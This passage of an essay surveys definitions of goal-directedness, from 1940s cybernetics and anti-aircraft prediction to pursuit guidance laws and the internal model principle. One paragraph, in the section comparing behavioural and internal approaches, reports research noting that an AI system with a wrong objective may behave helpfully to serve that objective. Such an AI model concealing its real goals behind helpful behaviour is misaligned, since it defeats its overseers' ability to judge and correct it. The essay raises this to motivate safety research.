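# Goals without end-states: moving targets, endless improvement and the definition of goal-directedness

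## Three ways a goal can lack a final state

Goal-directedness is the property of aiming at a goal. A person walking to the station has it, but people have long disputed whether a guided missile, a plant or a computer program can have it too. Much of the dispute depends on what a goal is. The most common answer is that a goal is a state of the world that an agent (anything that acts on its surroundings) tries to achieve. LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness* (2024), a wiki entry on an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish, gives nearly the same definition. It adds that such an agent might represent the end-state it wants, compare this with its representation of the current world, and plan how to get from one to the other.

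A robot fetching coffee fits the definition well, because its job is over once the customer has the coffee. A homing missile is harder to fit. It has no fixed destination at launch. It follows the aircraft as it turns, so where the two meet depends on what the pilot does next. If a goal has to be a destination, the missile seems to have no goal, though few machines look more clearly aimed at something. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) uses a target-seeking torpedo as its example of a machine with a purpose of its own, even though it too defines a goal as a final condition.

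The complaint that such a system has "no end-state" can mean that its target moves, that its work never finishes, or that no state counts as best. A goal can have any one of these features without the others.

### Does the target stay put?

Whether a moving target rules out a final state depends on how much a state includes. A destination in ordinary speech is a place, but a state in AI is a description of everything relevant at one moment. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, require a state to contain all the information needed to predict the effects of an action and to tell whether the goal is satisfied. In one of their examples, a video game on a grid, the player collects four coins and uses a unit of fuel at each step. A state consists of the player's position, the fuel in the tank, and which coins the player has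 collected.

Suppose the goal is to hold all four coins and stand on square (1,1), with any amount of fuel left. Since the tank can hold from 0 to 20 units, up to twenty-one different states satisfy this goal. So an end-state can be a set of states, usually represented formally by a function, goal(*s*), which is true for every state *s* in the set and false for the rest.

The same device works for the missile. Its state has to include the aircraft's position, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the missile had hit anything. If *m* is the missile's position and *a* is the aircraft's, the end-state is the set of all pairs (*m*, *a*) in which the distance between the two is less than some small radius *r*. This set stays the same while both positions change, so a goal with a moving target still has a final state, even though it has no fixed final place. The moving target does make the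 task harder, because the missile needs fresh information about the target along the way.

A target can change in value as well as in location. For example, turning a thermostat from 19 degrees to 22 while the heating is on raises its target temperature.

### Is there a moment of completion?

A motorised camera that swivels to keep a runner in frame has a steering problem much like the missile's, since both must line up with a moving target. But no event completes the camera's task in the way that impact completes the missile's. Even when the runner is in the middle of the picture, the camera must keep turning to follow.

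Researchers who write planning programs distinguish achievement goals from maintenance goals. Poole and Mackworth define an achievement goal as a proposition that must be true in the final state, and a maintenance goal as one that must be true in every state the agent passes through. They note that maintenance goals are often safety goals, which require the agent to stay away from bad states. In *Describing objectives*, a guide to systems that select actions for characters, Ian Horswill writes of the state an achievement goal specifies, "Once you get into it, you're done." His example of a maintenance goal is staying alive. Not starving is another, because avoiding a condition is the same as maintaining its opposite.

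Nobody can check a maintenance goal by looking at a single state. A reading of 20 degrees at midnight doesn't show whether the thermostat kept the room warm all night. One needs the history, the whole sequence of states over time. Histories also matter for some goals that can be completed. Russell and Norvig, in the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their AI textbook, describe an automated taxi that can reach the passenger's destination by many sequences of actions, some quicker, safer or cheaper than others. The passenger arrives in every case, but the quality of the ride depends on what happened on the way, so they measure performance by scoring the sequence of states.

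The thermostat fits awkwardly with the textbook definition of a maintenance goal, which requires a condition to hold in every state. If the room starts at 12 degrees and the thermostat is set to 20, the condition is false in the first state, so the goal has already failed. Horswill's version, staying in a state one is already in, also leaves out warming the room. The goal is more naturally described as bringing the room to 20 degrees and then keeping it there, warming it again whenever it cools, for example because somebody opens a window.

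The thermostat's target of 20 degrees is not a final state. The room may reach that temperature a dozen times a day without completing the goal.

### Is there a best state?

The thermostat and the camera never finish, but each has a clear ideal. The thermostat's is the room at the set temperature, and the camera's is the runner in the frame. A person who is trying to get richer without a particular sum in mind has no such ideal, because they would prefer a larger fortune to any given one.

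Describing this case requires a preference ordering, which ranks states or histories from worse to better. In an example from Poole and Mackworth, a customer named Sam prefers cappuccino to black coffee and black coffee to tea. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) requires the ranking to be complete, reflexive and transitive. It is complete if, of any two outcomes, one is at least as good as the other (ties are allowed), and reflexive if each outcome is at least as good as itself. Transitivity means that if cappuccino is at least as good as coffee, and coffee is at least as good as tea, then cappuccino is at least as good as tea. An outcome may be the state in which a plan ends or the entire history of states over the agent's lifetime.

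A utility function expresses such a ranking in numbers, with higher numbers for better options. Cappuccino might get 3, coffee 2 and tea 1. If only the order matters, 50, 2 and 1 would work equally well, and economists call the preference ordinal. If the sizes of the numbers also matter, as when Sam has to decide whether a better drink is worth a longer wait, the preference is cardinal.

Unlike Sam's ranking, the ranking of the person who wants to be richer has no top. If the utility of owning *w* pounds is *u*(*w*) = *w*, then owning *w* + 1 pounds always scores higher. A ranking can lack a top even when the scores have an upper limit. With *u*(*w*) = 1 − 1/*w*, for fortunes of a pound or more, each extra pound still raises the score, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Since the world holds only so much wealth, there may well be a largest fortune that the person could amass, but the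 ranking would still have no top.

Some goals that come in degrees do have a limit. Poole and Mackworth also list resource goals, such as using as little fuel as possible, where less is always better but improvement stops at zero.

The everyday end-state goal is a very simple ranking, with one level for the states that satisfy it and a lower level for all the others. Wellman and Doyle thought two levels were too few for most purposes. In their example, a hungry monkey has the goal of having bananas. Getting them at once and getting them much later, after slipping on a peel, satisfy the goal equally, so a planner that considers only the goal has no reason to choose one over the other. Later writers went further and defined goals in general as rankings of better and worse.

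### Five test cases

| Case | Does the target stay put? | Is there a moment of completion? | Is there a best state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missile chasing an aircraft | No | Yes, on contact | Yes, contact |
| A thermostat | Yes, unless someone turns the dial | No | Yes, the room at the set temperature |
| A camera keeping a runner in frame | No | No | Yes, the runner in frame |
| A person trying to get richer | There is no target amount | No | No |
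| A clock | There is no obvious target | No | None that its movement favours |

Rosenblueth and colleagues used the clock as a counterexample to the view that all machines are purposeful. They granted that a clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but argued that it doesn't move towards any specific final condition. Many people would agree that a clock has no goal. But the thermostat and the camera never reach a point where their task is complete either. Anyone who drops the requirement of a final condition so that those two count as goal-directed must either find another reason to exclude the clock or count it as goal-directed too.

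The clock's row can also be challenged. One could argue that a clock's hands pursue the correct time, a target that moves constantly and is never permanently reached. The clock would then belong with the camera. The three questions classify goals already identified, but they don't help decide whether a system has a goal.

### Looking at behaviour and looking inside

We can make that decision by examining an object's output and how it relates to the input, which Rosenblueth and colleagues called a behaviouristic study, or by examining how the object is organised inside, which they called a functional study. For the missile, a behaviouristic study would involve comparing its flight path with the aircraft's, and a functional study would involve opening the casing to look for a sensor connected to the fins. Current work on AI is divided in the same way. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of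 the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) sort existing proposals into behavioural ones, which estimate goal-directedness from what a system does, and mechanistic ones, which look for goals in its internal states.

The choice matters because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Russell and Norvig compare two designs for their taxi. One follows a fixed rule to brake when the car in front is braking. The other works out that the car in front will slow down and that braking is the only way to avoid hitting it. An observer would see both taxis brake, but may see them behave differently when it rains. The second taxi can revise its estimate of how well its brakes work, which changes all the relevant behaviour, while an engineer would have to rewrite many of the first taxi's rules. So an observer can learn about a taxi's mechanism from its behaviour, but only by seeing it in enough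 different conditions.

Some definitions leave out a system's internal workings by design. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) describes a system by its target set, the small set of states it tends towards, and its basin of attraction, the larger set of starting states from which it tends there. For a ball in a valley, the target set is the ball at the bottom, and the basin is every position from which the ball rolls down to it. The ball doesn't need to represent the bottom of the valley for this description to apply. LessWrong uses "implicit goal-directedness" for similar agents, which bring their surroundings to a certain state or set of states without representing it internally. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies "wanting" to any AI that keeps reorienting towards some target whatever obstacles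 it meets, and makes no claim about the AI's inner states.

Others think this is too broad. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from mechanisms that store and stabilise information about one.

Both approaches have problems, which Rajcic and Søgaard illustrate with a mouse that runs through a maze to some cheese. Its run is consistent with wanting that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Looking inside the mouse may not settle the matter, because two animals could seek cheese by different internal means, and a mouse might register only that it is looking for something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That is a strong conclusion to draw from the ambiguity of each method used alone, and some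 researchers now combine the two. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the moves of an agent built on a language model with the best possible moves, and also analyses the model's internal representations. The agent had to cross a grid to a goal state, which is the kind of task the everyday definition fits best.

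AI researchers want a definition so that they can find out what a system is pursuing before it does harm. Arghal and colleagues point out that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of a system's goals as systems grow more capable, since a system with the wrong objective may act helpfully when doing so serves that objective. They also report that researchers still have no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

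## 1943 to 1953: purpose defined by a final condition

The 1943 paper that defined a goal as a final condition grew out of the problem of shooting down aircraft. A shell could take up to 20 seconds to reach a bomber, so a gunner who fired at the bomber's present position would miss. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, volunteered for American war research in September 1940 and began building a machine to predict where the bomber would be. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003) describes how radar tracked the aircraft while the predictor worked out the statistics of its movements over the last several tens of seconds and extrapolated from them. The predictor couldn't assume a straight path, because pilots swerved. It started afresh with every aircraft, since one pilot's habits were a poor guide to another's.

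The predictor never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project was not a success, but that it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the current state of affairs and an intended one. Wiener couldn't see inside the enemy cockpit, but he didn't need to for his purposes. If an aircraft rocked from side to side every two seconds, the prediction was the same whether the cause was the pilot, a design fault or the wind. He came to treat pilot and aircraft together as a servomechanism, a machine that corrects its own errors, and he treated the gunner on his own side the same way. With the engineer Julian Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, he then extended the idea to animals and to human action in general.

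### Sorting behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined behaviour very broadly, as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, and then narrowed it through a series of divisions. The first division was by the source of the energy. In active behaviour the object supplies the energy, although it may have stored that energy earlier, as a wound clock does. A thrown stone behaves passively, because the thrower supplied the energy. A soaring bird also behaves passively, because it uses energy that remains in the air around it.

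In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow divided active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. They admitted this phrase was vague, but thought people knew purpose at first hand from voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to their mouth, but doesn't choose which muscles to contract or in what order. They also contrasted a gun with a target-seeking torpedo. A gun works the same way whether someone aims it or fires it at random. The torpedo steers by its target, so any description of how it works has to mention one.

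Purposeful behaviour may or may not involve feedback, in which some effect of a system's behaviour returns to it as input. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback devices, gives the example of a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. The microphone picks up the amplified sound, which is amplified again until it becomes a howl. This is positive feedback, which adds to the original signal. Rosenblueth and colleagues were interested in negative feedback, in which the remaining error guides the behaviour and the system acts to reduce it. They called purposeful behaviour of this kind "teleological", reviving an old word for explanation by ends.

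"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) gives a snake striking at a frog as an example of purpose without feedback. The strike is so quick that a nerve signal probably couldn't travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles in time to alter it. Yet the paper also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which seems to contradict the example. The requirement is probably only that information about the target must come in at some stage, and the snake gets it before the strike. An anti-aircraft shell can't be corrected after it leaves the gun either, so the gunner needed to predict where the target would be. A torpedo that listens for its target can make up for a poor initial aim, and continuous feedback is, according to the paper, especially useful when the target moves.

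They also divided behaviour with feedback by whether it involves prediction. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to, while a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse will be. They called this first-order prediction, because the cat has to foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must also foresee the stone's path, and shooting with a sling or a bow is of a higher order still. Prediction also depends on the senses. They argued that a bloodhound on a trail doesn't predict, because smell gives it information about distance but not about time. They guessed that rats and dogs couldn't manage third-order or fourth-order prediction, and that this might be part of how humans differ from other mammals, but they offered no experimental evidence.

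The orders of prediction rank how well a system can cope with a moving target, but they don't specify what the system is trying to achieve. For example, a slow amoeba and a clever cat could both be aiming to make contact with their targets.

### A final condition with no fixed place

In the full definition, a goal is a final condition in which the object "reaches a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. This condition is a relation between two things, such as contact between torpedo and ship, so the torpedo counts as purposeful wherever in the ocean they meet. Similarly, a passenger who wants to reach the platform as the train pulls in has a goal defined by a correlation in time, and still has it if the train is late.

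"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" doesn't keep to its own definition. It mentions "signals from the goal" and a goal that is not stationary. "Goal" here must mean the ship or the lamp, since a final condition neither moves nor emits light. The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected to this in 1963. Rózsahegyi (1969), in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, a Hungarian study of the concept of an inner goal in cybernetics, explains that the final condition comes later than the behaviour, so it can't send the signals that guide the behaviour. Scheffler concluded that the goal must be the target object, which exists all along.

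Rózsahegyi answered with a case that Rosenblueth and Wiener had themselves mentioned in 1950. One machine seeks light and another avoids it. Both may receive the same signals from the same lamp, but they have opposite goals because their internal wiring uses the signals in opposite ways. If the lamp were the goal, the two machines would have the same goal. This seems right, and it also removes the difficulty about time. The lamp's signals and the machine's wiring produce the movement in the present, and the movement tends to bring about a relation to the lamp, either contact or distance, so nothing in the future has to act on the present.

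The light-avoiding machine fits the word "final" less well. It has a definite relation to the lamp, being far enough away, but it never finishes avoiding the lamp, because it has to move again if someone carries the lamp closer.

### Thermostats, clocks and fortunes

A thermostat raises the same problem, as do most of the devices that engineers had built with negative feedback, because they have no final state to work towards. *The Engineering of Purpose* traces such devices back to Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC, who used a regulator to keep the water in a vessel at a constant level. The chapter explains the principle with the tank of a flush toilet, where a rising float closes the valve as the tank fills and opens it again after the next flush. James Watt's governor of 1788 let less steam into an engine that ran too fast and more into one that ran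 too slowly.

If "final" means last, the 1943 definition excludes them all, which would be strange for a paper about negative feedback. But at its end, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also describes teleological behaviour as behaviour controlled by the difference between the object's state at any time and the final state. For a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17, that difference is three degrees. On this reading, the "final state" is the state in which the difference is zero, however often the system reaches it and leaves it again. The thermostat then has a purpose, and so does the camera that keeps a runner in frame.

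This reading also gives a better reason for excluding the clock than the one in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", which was that the clock's movement has no specific final condition. An ordinary clock can't compare the time it shows with the correct time, so if it runs ten minutes slow, nothing in it responds to the error. Ktesibios's regulator was part of a water clock, which needed a steady flow to keep time. The regulator corrected errors in the water level but not in the hour. A modern clock that resets itself by a radio signal does correct errors in the hour, and would count as purposeful.

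The definition fits open-ended improvement even less well. Suppose a merchant who has a million pounds is trying to get richer. To calculate the merchant's error, one would have to subtract the million from the sum that would satisfy the merchant, and there is no such sum. The merchant's ranking of fortunes gives a direction but no distance to go. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides all active behaviour into purposeful and random, and makes purpose depend on a final condition, so the merchant's career would count as random. This is hard to accept, because the merchant compares prices all day and drops every product that loses money.

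A defender of the definition could credit the merchant with a series of final conditions, each of them reachable, such as earning more this year than last. But if the merchant passes this year's target in June and keeps trading just as hard until December, the target doesn't explain the trading after June. Positive feedback doesn't explain it either, although it does produce growth without a set limit. A howling loudspeaker gets louder because of where someone has put the microphone, whether or not the extra volume makes anything better.

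### The machine that overshoots

Negative feedback can keep a machine from reaching its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagined a machine built to run into a moving light, steering by the light's direction and intensity. When the light shifts to one side, the machine turns toward it but swings too far. It then receives an even stronger signal to turn back and overshoots on the other side.

A machine that corrects too strongly can increase its error with each turn. Suppose the light moves ten degrees to the right, and the machine always turns by two and a half times its error. It turns 25 degrees and ends up pointing 15 degrees too far to the right. It then turns back by 37.5 degrees and ends up 22.5 degrees too far to the left. A machine that turned by only half its error would be five degrees off after one turn and two and a half after the next. Delay can have the same effect as overcorrection,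 because a late correction may push the machine further in the direction it is already swinging. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" describes this as feedback without enough damping, which turns from negative to positive at certain frequencies of oscillation.

They saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Such a patient shows no obvious disorder at rest, but when the patient is asked to carry a glass of water from a table to the mouth, the hand swings more widely as the glass approaches, and the water spills. They suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Their only support was the resemblance between the two kinds of failure. This was a reasonable basis for a hypothesis, but different mechanisms can fail in similar ways, and they had deliberately set aside the internal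 organisation of what they were comparing.

The patient never gets the glass to the mouth and the machine never hits the light, yet "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" describes both as purposeful. So a system can have a goal without ever reaching the final condition, and an observer who assumed that the machine's goal was wherever it ended up would be wrong.

### The exchange of 1950

Wiener's book *Cybernetics*, published in 1948, brought the earlier paper to wide attention. Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, then criticized the paper almost line by line. *Philosophy of Science* published his criticisms in October 1950, together with a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener and his rejoinder.

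Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected first that "behaviour" was defined too broadly. If any change relative to the surroundings counts, a still object behaves whenever things move around it. He also pointed out that "correlation" appears only once in the 1943 paper and is never defined. In ordinary usage, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, and any two things do.

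The complaint about behaviour is weak. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" already says that the term is too broad to be useful until it is divided up, and a motionless rock does not fall into the active group. The complaint about correlation is more serious. A stone that rolls to a halt three metres from a tree has reached a definite correlation in space with the tree. If every resting place satisfies that part of the definition, only the words "directed to" can distinguish purposeful behaviour from other behaviour, and the paper hardly explains them.

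Najafi and Galison list Taylor's counterexamples to the 1943 paper's definition of purpose. A clock runs for years and breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve. A brick falls off a building and kills a passer-by. Someone adds a lead weight to the rim of a roulette wheel, which the 1943 paper had named as a machine designed for purposelessness. Each process ends in a definite condition that is correlated with some other object or event, so by that definition the condition would seem to be its goal.

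The brick is the weakest of these cases because its fall is passive behaviour, and the 1943 scheme limited purpose to active behaviour. The clock is a stronger case because it runs on energy stored in its own spring or weights. As Rózsahegyi presents it, Rosenblueth and Wiener held that where the hands stop has no bearing on how the clock ran before. In support of this, if the calendar had put New Year's Eve a day later, the clock would still have stopped at the same moment, whereas a torpedo would have changed course if the ship had. But this answer makes no use of the final condition. The torpedo differs from the clock because its behaviour depends on where the target is, and philosophers after 1950 based new definitions on this kind of dependence.

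They conceded that a loaded roulette wheel is purposeful and said only that it is passive, unlike a guided missile. In 1943 they had treated purposeful behaviour as a subdivision of active behaviour, so this concession considerably enlarged the category. It was also unnecessary. The loaded wheel comes to rest with its heavy side down for the same reason that a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley, whatever number anyone has bet on. They could have said that the wheel only serves the purpose of the person who loaded it, but they were reluctant to explain any machine's purpose by human purposes, which they regarded as irrelevant to the question.

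They defended that attitude with an example, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if sense organs and mechanical controls guided it instead of a human driver. The substitution would probably make no important difference to predictions of the car's movements.

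In the rejoinder, Taylor accepted the criticism that he had offered no account of purpose himself, and gave one. He proposed that an agent acts purposefully when it desires something in the future and behaves as it does because it believes that this will bring the thing about. The agent need not be conscious of the desire or the belief. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor added that the cyberneticists' thesis wasn't new. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed a nearly identical one in 1917, using the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples.

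Taylor's account easily covers goals that have no final condition, because people can desire to stay warm or to be richer than they are. Unconscious beliefs are a problem for it. We credit the man with a belief about the chair because of his behaviour in sitting on it, so Rosenblueth and Wiener could ask why the torpedo's turning doesn't show an equally unconscious belief about where the ship is. Taylor needed some further difference between the man and the torpedo, which a definition in terms of belief and desire doesn't provide.

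### Having a purpose and serving one

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, proposed such a difference in a 1953 essay, *A Critique of Cybernetics*. He accused the cyberneticists of confusing serving a purpose with having one. A target-seeking torpedo serves the purpose of the navy that launched it. To have a purpose of its own, Jonas argued, it would need more than a sensor connected to a rudder. In an animal, interest in the outcome links perception to movement. The animal goes after food because it is hungry, and hunger matters to it because it has to eat to go on existing. A machine with feedback still exists when it is switched off, but an organism dies if its metabolism stops.

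The objection still has defenders. In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) draws on mid-century philosophers who criticised cybernetics, and argues that a goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it. A knife gets its function from the person who makes or uses it, whereas an organism's own activity directs it towards its growth, survival and reproduction. Nahas thinks it was a mistake to model the purposes of living things on those of artefacts, because an artefact has a purpose only if an agent already exists to give it one.

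The cyberneticists' best answer compares the torpedo with a gun. Both serve the navy's purpose, so that can't be what distinguishes them, but an observer who knew nothing about navies could discover the difference by moving the target. Rózsahegyi makes a similar point about a hunting rifle, while agreeing with the critics that only human goals can explain why anyone built a torpedo to hit ships. The designers explain where the torpedo's goal-directedness came from, but what it consists of is a separate question, which the feedback answers. An outside origin also doesn't show that a system lacks a goal, since a soldier who adopts an objective because an officer ordered it may pursue it as wholeheartedly as any other.

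Jonas's remaining claim, about interest, doesn't depend on origins. Engineers can imitate part of what he described. By 1953 the neurophysiologist Grey Walter had already built small wheeled robots that acted to keep themselves running, returning to a lighted hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. Jonas could reply that a robot with a flat battery has come to no harm, because anyone can recharge it later, while an animal that has starved to death can't be revived. This difference in how much depends on success may be a good reason to say that nothing matters to the robot. It is a weaker reason to deny that the robot is heading for the hutch, and the 1943 definition required only that kind of direction.

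Jonas's own example raises a different problem for that definition. An animal never finishes keeping itself alive, and the only final condition its life reaches is death, which it was working to avoid. If staying alive is the clearest case of having a purpose, then purpose doesn't require a final condition, even in the creatures Jonas wanted to limit it to.

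## From the 1940s: how a pursuer follows a moving target

A hunt, unlike staying alive, has a final condition. It ends when the falcon catches the pigeon. But the pigeon keeps moving, so the falcon has no fixed place to fly to. Engineers faced the same problem in the 1940s, when they began building homing missiles to hit aircraft. The steering rules they developed take only a line or two to state, and biologists have since found that some of them describe the flights of hunting animals.

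The simplest rule is pure pursuit, which means heading straight at the target at every moment. Proportional navigation is a rule about turning. It depends on the line of sight, the straight line from the pursuer to the target. When this line rotates, the pursuer turns in the same direction, but *N* times as fast:

rate of turn = *N* × rate at which the line of sight rotates

Brighton, Thomas and Taylor (2017) note in *Terminal attack trajectories of peregrine falcons are described by the proportional navigation* that the navigation constant, *N*, usually lies between 3 and 5 in missiles, and that the rule requires no information about the target's distance or speed. Sailors use the same geometry to avoid collisions. If another ship gets closer while staying on the same compass bearing, the two ships are on course to collide. A missile turns until the target's bearing stops changing, to put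 itself on such a course.

### Three routes to the same target

Suppose a target moves east at speed 1, and a pursuer with speed 2 starts 10 units south of it. If the target is certain to keep its course, the pursuer can aim ahead of it. To stay directly south of the target, the pursuer must also move east at speed 1, so its heading θ, measured from north, must satisfy 2 sin θ = 1, which gives 30 degrees east of north. Its northward speed is 2 cos 30°, or about 1.73, so it covers the 10 units in about 5.8 time units. The target stays due north of the pursuer throughout, so the line of sight never rotates.

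Under pure pursuit, the pursuer sets off due north, turns toward the east as the target gets ahead, and eventually approaches the target from behind. The path is a curve, but the length of the chase is simple to calculate. Let *r* be the distance between the two, *s* the distance by which the target is further east, and φ the angle between the line of sight and due east. Then *r* changes at the rate cos φ − 2, and *s* at the rate 1 − 2 cos φ. The cos φ terms cancel in the rate of change of 2*r* + *s*, so 2*r* + *s* falls by exactly 3 in every time unit. It starts at 20 and is zero at the moment of contact, so the chase takes 20/3, or about 6.7, time units.

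A pursuer using proportional navigation with *N* = 3 might also set off due north. At first the line of sight rotates by 5.7 degrees per time unit, so the pursuer turns three times as fast, at about 17 degrees per time unit. As its heading moves ahead of the line of sight, the rotation slows. The heading settles at about 43 degrees east of north, with the target on a steady bearing of about 14 degrees. This pursuer arrives later than one that left on the ideal course, because it started in the wrong direction, but it gets onto a collision course without measuring the target's speed. If the target turned, the line of sight would begin to rotate again and the pursuer would turn too.

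Pure pursuit is the special case of the same rule in which *N* is 1 and the pursuer starts out pointing at the target. The pursuer then turns exactly as fast as the line of sight, so it keeps pointing at the target. If *N* is very high, the pursuer cancels any rotation of the line of sight almost at once, so the bearing hardly changes. Engineers call this parallel navigation.

### A map centred on the target

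The meeting place is 5.8 units east of the target's starting point on the ideal course and 6.7 units east under pure pursuit. The meeting place seems to depend on how the pursuer steers only because the map is fixed to the ground.

Subtracting the target's position from every position gives a map on which the target always sits at (0, 0). The pursuer starts at (0, −10). On the ideal course its velocity is 1 to the east and 1.73 to the north. Subtracting the target's velocity of 1 to the east leaves only the northward part, so on this map the pursuer travels in a straight line from (0, −10) to (0, 0). Under pure pursuit it follows a curve that bulges to the west and also ends at (0, 0). The destination is therefore a fixed point on this map, whatever route the pursuer takes.

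Missile engineers use this map too. In *Modern Homing Missile Guidance Theory and Techniques*, Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd (2010) describe the state of a chase by the relative position and relative velocity of missile and target. They treat any acceleration by the target as a disturbance, much as one might treat a gust of wind. When a pilot swerves, the goal stays fixed on the map and the missile is pushed away from it.

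So a chase after a moving target has an end-state, as the 1943 definition implies, and that end-state can include more than contact. Two docking spacecraft must arrive at the same place with the same velocity. Palumbo and colleagues simulated a version of this rendezvous problem in which the pursuer flies at 1,000 metres per second and the target at 500, the same ratio as in the example above. The more heavily they penalised a difference in final velocity, the more the pursuer's path bowed outwards, so that the pursuer could line up with the target's path before arriving.

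The change of map doesn't help with every kind of pursuit. A car that follows another at a distance of 30 metres also has a fixed point to aim for, 30 metres behind the origin, but reaching it doesn't complete the task, because the driver has to stay there for the whole journey. A target may also be too fast to catch. If it flees due north at speed 3, the pursuer falls one unit further behind in every unit of time. The end-state still exists, at (0, 0), but the pursuer is moving away from it, so an observer could identify the goal only from how the pursuer steers.

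### Why a follower lags behind

Following can fail in its own way, by leaving a gap between where something is and where it should be. Engineers call this gap tracking error. Suppose a follower moves along a straight track behind a target, and its controller sets its speed to *k* times the gap. If the target moves at a steady speed *v*, the gap grows until the follower is moving just as fast, and then stays the same. *k* times the gap then equals *v*, so the gap is *v*/*k*. With *v* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, the follower stays 2 units behind. It can't close the gap, because with no gap its speed would be zero.

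Raising *k* to 5 cuts the lag to 0.2, but no value of *k* eliminates it. A high *k* also amplifies errors in measuring the gap, and when measurements arrive late, it can cause the kind of overshooting Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow described in 1943.

The usual remedy is integral action, which adds a response to the error accumulated over time. Suppose the controller sets the follower's speed to 0.5 times the present gap plus 0.05 times the accumulated gap. As long as the follower lags, the accumulated gap grows and adds more to the follower's speed. The system settles when the present gap is zero and the accumulated gap is 20. The accumulated term alone then gives a speed of 0.05 × 20 = 1, which matches the target's speed.

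This works only for steady motion. If the target speeds up by 0.1 in every time unit, a constant gap of 2 opens up again, and the engineer has to add another stage of accumulation to remove it. A target that sways from side to side requires a component that can oscillate at the same frequency.

### The internal model principle

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham turned this pattern into a theorem, the internal model principle, in papers of 1975 and 1976. *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reviews the theorem and its descendants. Suppose a controller brings the tracking error to zero for every signal of a certain type, such as every steady motion, and still does so when the properties of the thing it controls change somewhat. Then the controller must receive the error as an input, and it must contain a part that can generate signals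 of that type by itself. In the example, this part is the stored number, which keeps producing a steady speed after the gap has closed, with no further information from outside.

The principle allows an inference from behaviour to mechanism, which is rare in this subject, but only under strict conditions. The tracking must be perfect in the long run, so a follower that lags by 2 units needs no internal model. The tracking must also stay perfect when the controlled system changes. Bin and colleagues explain why with a trivial system whose output never changes, whatever happens to it. Its output is perfectly regulated, even though it contains no model of anything. The original theorem applies to linear systems, in which doubling every input doubles every output.

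Researchers have extended the principle to nonlinear systems, which include nearly all living things, but with limits. One version, by Eduardo Sontag, replaces the requirement of robustness with a requirement that the output respond to sudden changes in the input. It applies only to signals that keep returning close to where they began, so it doesn't cover a target that recedes at a steady speed, the textbook case in the linear theory. Bin and colleagues also report a proof that, for nonlinear systems facing arbitrary disturbances, no controller with a finite number of internal variables can guarantee zero error.

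The word "model" can also suggest more than the theorem proves. The bacterium *E. coli* swims towards nutrients by responding to changes in their concentration, and it stops responding when the concentration is constant. Bin and colleagues identify its internal model as a chemical modification of its receptors, which accumulates error as the follower's stored number does. It models the outside world only in the sense that it can reproduce a constant.

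The principle has recently attracted interest in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that looks for mathematical accounts of what agents are. If every system that performs well enough had to contain certain structures, researchers could draw conclusions about a powerful AI's insides from its success. *The internal model principle*, a post on LessWrong, explains an abstract version of the theorem by Wonham that drops the differential equations. A controller and its environment change together, step by step, according to a fixed rule, and they always stay within a set of good states. The version has two main conditions:

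- **Detectability.** Someone who knew the rule and watched only the controller for long enough could work out the state in which the whole system started.
- **Feedback structure.** While the system is in a good state, the controller's next state depends only on the controller's present state, because there is no error to correct.

Each state of the controller therefore corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system, so an observer can track what the environment is doing by watching the controller.

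A reader commented that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion. The post's author largely agreed, and replied that Wonham's real claim is that working controllers meet the conditions. The follower with integral action meets the feedback condition, since its stored number stays the same while the gap is zero. Detectability is easier to satisfy than it looks, because the post's author recommends relabelling two states of the environment as one if they make no difference to the controller. The controller then models its environment, but only because the relabelling has removed every distinction the controller can't make. The fixed-rule condition also excludes a pilot who swerves at random, the case for which Wiener had wanted a predictor.

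### Falcons

Brighton and colleagues tested which steering rule peregrine falcons use. They fitted eight captive birds with cameras and with GPS loggers that recorded position five times a second. In some flights a falconer threw a food lure into the air, and in others a small remote-controlled aircraft towed the lure. The aircraft's pilot was told to make the lure swing unpredictably. They got good data on 55 attack passes, including five at a live mallard that had landed to take cover.

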